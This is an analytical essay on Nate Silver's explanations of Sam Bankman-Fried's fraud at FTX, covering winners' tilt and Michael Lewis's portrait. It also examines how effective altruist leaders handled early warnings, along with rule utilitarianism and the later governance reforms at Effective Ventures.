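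Silver also uses the poker concept of "tilt" to explain how judgement goes wrong. Tilt means playing emotionally in a way that lowers expected value. Silver thinks winners' tilt, which follows a run of successful bets, can be just as bad as the more familiar kind that follows losses. Winners forget how lucky they were. In a tournament with 10,000 entrants, he says, the best player in the world might have a one in 1,000 chance of winning. That is ten times the average, but he would still nearly always lose. The effect is strongest when the winning bets were contrarian, because the winner has both made money and proved people wrong. In *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, Silver told Hickey that someone who has done this twice thinks he is "God's gift to investing".

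Silver's main examples of winners' tilt are Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. Wiblin raised the general pattern while he and Silver were discussing Bankman-Fried, whose fortune, by Lewis's account, went from zero to $22 billion in 18 months. Winners' tilt may have made Bankman-Fried bolder in 2021, but it can't have started the trouble, because his judgement was already poor before he succeeded. Alameda's staff walked out a year before FTX opened, when the firm didn't know how much money it had or where the money was.

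### How Silver combines them

In his most compact explanation, given to Confino, Silver blamed the combination of Bankman-Fried being "terrible at risk assessment", being willing to gamble everything, and having a "bizarre cult of personality" around him. These factors make each other worse. On this account, Bankman-Fried made enormous bets on bad estimates. Fear of ruin would have kept his bets small enough to survive his mistakes, and better estimates would at least have made his bets good on average. Nobody stopped him, because he had recruited true believers and lived in an isolated compound in the Bahamas. Ellison was his on-and-off girlfriend, and Silver adds that Bankman-Fried's parents worked for the company.

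Silver's emphasis varies with the occasion. In the book, as the Washington Examiner quotes it, he settles on "impulsive overconfidence", which mostly faults Bankman-Fried's judgement, though the reviewer thinks Silver ends up as baffled as anyone. Publishers Weekly's *On the Edge* (2024) finds something darker in the same book, a recklessness that "shades too far into nihilism". In interviews Silver talks more readily about fraud, pathology and self-destruction, probably in part because of his hosts' questions: Cowen brought up "sociopath" and Wiblin the effects of success. Silver seems to have left ideas, character and miscalculation unranked all along rather than changed his mind.

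Silver's combined explanation accounts for why Bankman-Fried lost the money better than for why he lied about it. Overconfident traders often go bankrupt without falsely telling customers that nobody is touching their deposits. Wiblin put a version of this to Silver. He suggested that Bankman-Fried may have had the wrong values rather than been wrong to use expected value, and that his calculation should have included a massive penalty for stealing. Silver didn't really answer, and discussed whether Bankman-Fried had an urge to destroy himself instead.

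Wiblin's suggestion deserved a reply because it accounts for the lying. It also supports the argument from ideas more than he may have intended. A strict utilitarian counts only the harm theft does, so anyone who adds a separate penalty for theft is no longer a strict utilitarian. A big enough prize will outweigh any finite penalty, and Bankman-Fried thought in trillions. If no prize can outweigh the penalty, it works as an absolute rule against stealing.

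### Michael Lewis's portrait

Lewis saw more of Bankman-Fried than Silver did and came away more sympathetic. He still told Freakonomics Radio that Bankman-Fried "misappropriated funds", that customers' dollars had gone into Alameda's accounts from the beginning and stayed there, and that he would have voted to convict. But Lewis thinks Bankman-Fried sincerely believes that he did nothing wrong and that his only error was not paying attention. That would explain why Bankman-Fried stayed in the Bahamas when he could have fled, and why he took the stand.

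Lewis illustrates the inattention with an anecdote from the run on FTX. Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh were in a room trying to work out where their money was when a Bahamian bank rang to tell them they had $300 million on deposit there, which none of them had known. Bankman-Fried's mother goes further in *Breaking My Silence*, citing balance sheets that Wang prepared during the crisis, which showed FTX to be solvent. Ray wouldn't rely on them because they dated from when Bankman-Fried still controlled the company.

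Such chaos can hide a shortfall even from the person responsible for it. But prosecutors told the jury that deliberately not looking is no defence, and by the end Bankman-Fried had strong reasons to check.

In Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried's character led him to his ideas. He realised when young that he didn't feel what other people feel and could do harm as a result, so he gave himself a noble goal as a kind of substitute for conscience. Lewis accepts that the goal then worked as moral licensing, in which doing good in one part of life seems to permit bad behaviour in another. Lewis's account connects the two explanations better than anything in Silver's interviews, but it depends heavily on what Bankman-Fried told him about himself.

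Reviewers were hard on Lewis's book. *The New York Times* wrote that he had a front-row seat "from which he could apparently see nothing". Heicklen objects more specifically that Bankman-Fried stated his beliefs as probabilities, which made self-serving claims sound careful, and that Lewis never asked where the numbers came from. Silver does much better here because he at least asks whether the odds were any good. Lewis replies that he began writing in January 2023, when he knew what had happened, and that a book without Bankman-Fried's charm couldn't explain why so many clever people fell for him.

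Lewis also doubts the witnesses. Singh told the jury he had been miserable in the months before the collapse because he knew they were doing wrong. But Lewis had interviewed him at length around then and found him "giddy". Witnesses who hope for shorter sentences have a reason to remember feeling guilty. However, people hiding a fraud can seem cheerful to a visiting author, and Lewis noticed nothing wrong until FTX failed.

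### The comparison with Sam Altman

*On the Edge* also compares Bankman-Fried with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was taking off just as FTX collapsed. Altman, too, thinks in expected values. He told Silver in 2022 that AI might go catastrophically wrong but was worth the risk because it could also end global poverty. Silver doubts that Altman would gamble the world on a 50/50 coin flip, although one of Silver's sources thought he might at 90/10. Silver was also reassured to read Altman say that he cares far more about his family and friends than about strangers, which no strict utilitarian would say.

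Wiblin took Silver to mean that Altman just makes better bets. He replied that this isn't much of a structural difference, since both men would still be gambling with other people's welfare, and suggested two more fundamental differences. First, Bankman-Fried told his customers that their money was safe, whereas Altman has said openly that AI could kill everyone, so anyone who objects can try to have his company regulated. Second, FTX's customers bore the losses but had no share in the gains, whereas everybody could benefit if AI goes well.

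Silver agreed that the deception mattered. But Wiblin may be too generous about Altman's openness. A few minutes earlier, Silver had attributed the OpenAI board's 2023 attempt to remove Altman to a lack of transparency and internal struggles. The chance of benefiting from AI also doesn't mean that people have agreed to its risks. Silver made that point himself when he asked Carroll on Mindscape what gave Bankman-Fried the right to press the button "for 50/50 odds, or even for 90/10 odds". He compared it with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when physicists worried about a very small chance of igniting the atmosphere. A government ran that test, he said, so it had at least some consent from the public. Dave Karpf, who reviewed *On the Edge* for *Foreign Policy*, complains that the book has no notion of systemic risk, which is roughly the danger that one person's losses will spread to people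 who took no part in the bet. Silver's remarks to Carroll come closer to addressing that danger than his discussion of good and bad estimators does.

Better odds wouldn't have excused Bankman-Fried. Even if his investments had had a 95 percent chance of paying off, his customers could at most have gotten their own money back, so they would have faced an average loss of 5 percent, or $400 million on $8 billion of deposits. Any chance of loss would have made this a bad bet for them. People who knew they were financing Alameda's trades expected to be paid for it, and in the firm's early days its effective altruist backers charged 50 percent interest.

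## What Silver thinks effective altruism should learn

Silver likes most of what effective altruists do. He told 80,000 Hours that they are mostly sincere, unselfish and very intelligent, and that the billionaires who give under their influence do a huge amount of good. When Wiblin asked whether anyone did philanthropy better than Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-backed funder now called Coefficient Giving, Silver could suggest only the Gates Foundation. He guessed that money spent on malaria nets in Africa does about 100,000 times as much good as money given to Harvard's endowment. He would like governments to reason this way more often, within limits set by individual rights.

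Silver has less faith in the movement's finer calculations. Gamblers who have used up the easy bets have to look for smaller and smaller advantages, where a slight error in the model can turn a good bet into a bad one. He also thinks people first call a number a rough guess and later forget that it was one. His example is weighting animals' welfare by their number of neurons, which could make an elephant worth more than a person.

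### The poker player's detector

Silver thinks effective altruists are slow to learn the limits of their models because they suffer little themselves when their judgement proves wrong. Poker players lose money when they believe the wrong person. On Conversations with Tyler, he said poker players have "really good BS detectors" because they have watched plenty of clever young men win a couple of tournaments and turn out to be bluffers. He said effective altruists are "a little bit too trusting".

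Silver's book quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum close to the movement, as saying that effective altruism in 2022 "felt like the world's biggest trust bubble". In such a bubble, people trust somebody because others seem to, and nobody checks. Silver described the same thing happening outside the movement, where people assumed that someone else had looked into Bankman-Fried because he appeared with Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, had his company's name on a Miami arena and won praise from the venture capital firm Sequoia.

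But Sequoia is an awkward example for Silver, because venture capitalists do have skin in the game. So did Alameda's first backers in the movement. The currency trader Luke Ding invested $6 million and the programmer Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Silver himself noticed signs that FTX might collapse but none that its founder was committing crimes, according to Peter McCluskey's *Book review* of *On the Edge*.

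Practice at spotting deception may matter more than the stakes. A regular poker player faces bluffers every night and often learns who was bluffing, but a charity may only ever encounter one enormous fraud. It can't learn by trial and error, so it needs routine checks.

### Whether anyone could have known

Silver says the usual defence is to ask who could have known that Bankman-Fried would be a once-in-a-generation fraud, and attributes it to Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read. Alexander's own version, in *Open Thread 250* (2022), is more specific. He wrote it just after the collapse, when effective altruists were blaming themselves for missing the signs. He told them that the word for working out which financial firms are worse than everybody thinks "is 'finance'". Investors, traders, hostile journalists and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was working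 with Bankman-Fried on crypto regulation, had all missed the fraud, he wrote. He added that anyone who thought they could do better should start a company, make $10 billion and give it to the victims.

Alexander's defence is convincing for the people he was reassuring, people like an AI researcher who had looked FTX up online before accepting a $5,000 grant. It is much less convincing for the movement's leaders, because former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had told some of them things that an online search would not have turned up.

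According to TIME, Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of these leaders in 2018 and 2019: Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. MacAskill heard from at least three people, and the magazine's sources say he and Beckstead heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried had lied, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

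Alameda's managers had put much of this in writing in April 2018, in a document they prepared for their confrontation with Bankman-Fried. They accused him of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He had also registered himself as the firm's sole owner, although his colleagues believed they had agreed he would own 40 percent. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, said he made no distinction between the firm's capital and its trading capital: "It was all one pool." Four years later, FTX's deposits were also mixed with Alameda's money.

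Several of TIME's sources are anonymous, and some had fallen out with Bankman-Fried, but the document dates from 2018. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had also reported the argument about him soon after the bankruptcy. TIME's sources say leaders played down the complaints as ordinary startup squabbles. MacAskill declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions while an investigation was under way. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked him in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

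None of the early employees foresaw a fraud on this scale. As one of them notes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, they had left before FTX existed, so they could hardly have known how it would treat Alameda. In the discussion under *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, one commenter argues that rumour mills are poor at detecting fraud. Another grants that nobody could have been expected to guess the scale of the wrongdoing, but asks whether people knew enough to start keeping their distance. The leaders who had heard the warnings did know enough, because Bankman-Fried's entire management team had resigned over his conduct, and that was reason to decline to vouch for him even if nobody could predict a theft.

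Silver's answer to Alexander is much the same. He says that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy in his "core activities", rather than hiding some vice unrelated to his work, and that a movement devoted to assessing risks should have assessed the risks to itself. He mentions the unhappy former staff but puts more weight on the coin-flip interview with Cowen, which is weaker evidence if Bankman-Fried was only philosophizing. Hindsight makes such remarks look more sinister. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of "selective amnesia" among respectable people who now say they always knew. That complaint doesn't apply to the warnings from Alameda, which people gave at the time.

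### How much one disaster should change

Alexander returned to the subject in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), arguing that people should already expect terrible things to happen now and then, so a single case should change their estimates only a little. For example, someone who can't decide whether the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic is 33 percent or 10 percent a decade has an overall estimate of about 21 percent, and one confirmed leak should raise it only to about 27.5 percent.

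Alexander adds that people drew opposite lessons from the movement's two worst disasters. After FTX collapsed, they told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive even without conclusive evidence. After OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, the lesson was never to accuse a chief executive without such evidence.

Silver thinks effective altruists have to "update significantly", because their world is small and Bankman-Fried was a large part of it. The arithmetic can support Silver or someone who disagrees with him. Suppose an effective altruist thought it equally likely that the chance of a major donor turning out to be a fraud was 30 percent a decade or 1 percent. His overall estimate would be 15.5 percent, and a single case should raise it to 29 percent. The more seriously he had taken the idea that such a fraud was nearly impossible, the more he would have to change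 his mind.

FTX also provided more than one data point, since leaders had apparently discounted warnings from several people over two years. Alexander himself allows that people may change their minds more when an event reveals a deeper flaw in their model. His two lessons also conflict less than he suggests, because refusing to endorse a chief executive requires much less evidence than firing him.

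### The exploitation argument

Silver's more ambitious criticism comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium is a situation where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Silver told 80,000 Hours that this idea matters more in his book than expected value does. In a world of eight billion people pursuing their own ends, somebody will eventually find any weakness they can profit from. If a government bails out banks that make reckless bets, some will in time build the bailout into their models. Similarly, a movement that trusts strangers and won't defend itself will attract people who want its money or reputation, and if it tolerates dishonesty, dishonest people will rise within it.

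Silver concludes that effective altruists should be more willing to "counterpunch" and should be "somewhat partial" towards their own group. Cowen agreed that there is no "incentive compatibility" without some partiality. An arrangement is incentive-compatible if people serve their own interests by following it. Cowen meant that few people will keep following an arrangement that gives no special weight to them and those close to them.

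Alameda's early history fits the point about exploitation. Bankman-Fried recruited staff by telling them the firm was an effective altruist project, and TIME's sources say that without the movement's donors he would have needed months to raise close to as much money. They also say the terms were favourable, which is hard to reconcile with the 50 percent interest that some backers charged. He later gained a reputation for selflessness, which FTX used in its advertisements.

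But it doesn't follow that the movement should be more partial. Wiblin thought the natural reading of Silver's argument was that it should draw clearer boundaries and do more for the people inside them. Bankman-Fried was already an insider, since MacAskill had persuaded him in 2013 to earn money to give away, and by Bouscal's account MacAskill sided with him against Mac Aulay in 2018. More loyalty to insiders would probably have protected him for longer. Impartial giving doesn't require indiscriminate trust, because a charity can give malaria nets to strangers without believing everything a donor says.

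A simple model shows what checks could do instead. Suppose a cheat gains an amount G if nobody checks on him and loses an amount L if somebody does. If the movement checks a share q of the time, he can expect

(1 − q)G − qL

which is zero when q = G/(G + L). If he stands to gain $10 million or lose $40 million, checking just over a fifth of the time makes cheating a losing bet. If he would lose only $1 million, the movement has to check more than 90 percent of the time. The model assumes that checks always work and that the cheat cares about his losses, which is doubtful in Bankman-Fried's case. Still, nothing in it requires the movement to favour its own members.

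But somebody has to carry out the checks, and in 2018 that was risky. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence discouraged people from speaking up if they hoped to work for effective altruist organisations. Mac Aulay had to leave the country because her visa depended on her job at Alameda. Silver is right that good intentions won't make people take such risks, but protecting whistleblowers would address the problem more directly than group loyalty would.

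### Rule utilitarianism

Silver also objects to the ethics of Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who helped inspire the movement. Singer argues that a distant stranger's life counts as much as a neighbour's, and by Silver's account he thinks people should feel guilty about a good bottle of wine even after giving to charity. Silver prefers a compromise and thinks giving 10 percent of one's income is a reasonable norm. McCluskey quotes a test of impartiality from the book, in which a strict impartial utilitarian would have to accept the painless deaths of the ten people who matter most to them to save eleven random strangers.

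Silver is "almost ready to endorse" rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would produce the most wellbeing if generally adopted. It appeals to him as a game theorist because applying it means considering what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. He thinks this is far more robust than judging each act on its own, though harder to calculate.

Silver's two objections to Singer have different implications for FTX. A firm rule against using customers' deposits would have protected them, but caring more about his friends and family would not have, because most customers were strangers to Bankman-Fried.

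Wiblin replied that rule utilitarians struggle to say how general their rules should be. A utilitarian might begin with the rule that an exchange must never touch its customers' deposits. By his own standard, he could improve the rule by adding an exception for cases where borrowing the deposits would do great good and the exchange could certainly pay them back. The same reasoning leads to more exceptions, until the rule covers only one exchange on one day and he is judging single acts again. Wiblin didn't know how to solve this, but thought that following rules works "vastly better" in practice.

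Silver's idea of an equilibrium suggests a partial answer that he didn't give. A rule has to work when everyone knows about it. If exchanges were known to borrow deposits whenever they judged the cause good enough, few people would deposit anything, and there would be little to borrow. This argument doesn't address an exception that stays secret, and the borrowing at FTX was secret.

The advice was not new to effective altruists. In *Open Thread 250*, Alexander quotes warnings against harmful means that he, MacAskill and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had published years earlier. Alexander wrote in 2017 that people should do their legal duty first, then their moral duty, and only then use their remaining energy to improve the world. He also gives a practical reason for such rules. A gambler who has just lost everything usually panics and starts "grasping for unethical schemes", so the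 risk of a huge bet includes what he may do after losing it. Alameda was in roughly the gambler's position in mid-2022.

Wiblin told Silver that he had always understood effective altruism as an attempt to keep the good part of utilitarianism, helping others a great deal with little sacrifice, and drop the commitments that almost nobody accepts. Silver approved in principle, but said the movement still contained more of Singer's thinking than he would want. McCluskey thinks Silver makes the movement sound more utilitarian than it is in practice. He says most of the people who decide where its money goes reject pure utilitarianism and lean towards a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several ethical theories. Silver also prefers this approach.

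If McCluskey is right, Silver and most effective altruists already agree about the rules. But Bankman-Fried did not accept them, and publishing them did not stop him. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he had once considered worries about harmful misuse of the movement's ideas speculative and unlikely, but that he "was probably wrong."

### Breaking up the movement

Silver thinks effective altruism should be split up, as the US government broke up Standard Oil. He pictures separate groups for philanthropy and for threats to human survival, or an American branch and an Oxford one, competing but perhaps meeting at one big conference a year. The movement grew out of a few small networks of people who all knew each other, and he doubts that its structure can survive further growth. He also worries about groupthink and wants people from more disciplines, and more religious believers,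 to work on AI. Wiblin had some sympathy and said he rather wished the movement had divided into more camps, partly because outsiders can't tell whether effective altruists are "the poverty people" or "the AI people".

Splitting effective altruism into separate groups would limit the damage when one failed, and rivals would have less reason to keep quiet about each other's bad donors. But it would not have kept Bankman-Fried out, since he could have funded several groups at once, and competing groups might have shared warnings even less.

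The organisations have since done some of what Silver recommends. In 2022 many of the best-known projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, belonged to an umbrella charity called Effective Ventures, which had a British and an American arm. Neither arm had a chief executive, their only in-house lawyer had started in July, and they had no plan for what to do if one project endangered the rest, according to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) by Zach Robinson, who took over the American arm after the collapse.

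Effective Ventures then hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. Every board member in both countries left, for various reasons, and the charity put more weight on operational experience and less on philosophy when choosing new ones. It began running background checks on donors who gave more than a set amount, strengthened whistleblower protections and formalised its conflict-of-interest rules. It also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, which according to Longterm Wiki was everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Finally, the boards decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and close the umbrella organisation.

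The donor checks are close to what Silver's argument about trust calls for. The break-up resembles his proposal only in form, because it was meant to improve governance, not to create competition between schools of thought. A small group of people also remained in charge. When Robinson wrote, he was leading both the American arm and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he said was not ideal. Silver also wants effective altruists to speak more freely, but Effective Ventures responded to the crash by restricting what staff and board members could say in public. It did so on legal advice and later relaxed the policy, but Robinson accepts that the movement found it harder to work out what had happened because people with inside knowledge stayed silent.

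Investigators answered a narrower question than the one Silver raises. The law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), writing for the firm, noted that according to the testimony of the three cooperating witnesses, only they and Bankman-Fried had known. Britain's Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets. But a commenter on *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* found it frustrating that a movement partly built on criticising ineffective charities had lacked some basic controls at its core.

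None of these findings explains what leaders did with the warnings they received in 2018 and 2019. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the Effective Ventures board over its handling of the crisis. In *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, she called for an outside investigation of the movement's mistakes, with the results made public. In October 2024, Robinson wrote that Effective Ventures had no plans for further investigations.

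### Silver's verdict in 2025

Silver's public judgement became harsher. In 2024 he told Wiblin that effective altruists had perhaps become less trusting by about the right amount, though they were probably still too trusting. In August 2025 Cowen's *My excellent Conversation with Nate Silver* quoted him saying the movement "probably should have taken more reputational damage" over Bankman-Fried. He again cited the many warning signs, including Cowen's own interview with Bankman-Fried, and again compared effective altruists with poker players, who he said have similar minds but are "much more suspicious".

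Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former sports bettor who counts himself part of the River, had already objected in *Book Review* to how prominent Silver makes Bankman-Fried. He worries that *On the Edge* makes Bankman-Fried look more central to the River, and especially to effective altruism, than he was. But he understands why Silver used the interviews, which few writers would have left out.

The objection is persuasive for the River, since most poker players and investors had nothing to do with FTX, but it is weaker for effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave the movement's causes more than $160 million in under nine months of 2022, and MacAskill said that year the fund could be "an enormous inflection point". But Bankman-Fried mattered mainly as a donor and a public face. Very few of the people who would suffer the extra reputational damage Silver has in mind had any say in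 whether to trust him, and most had never heard the warnings.
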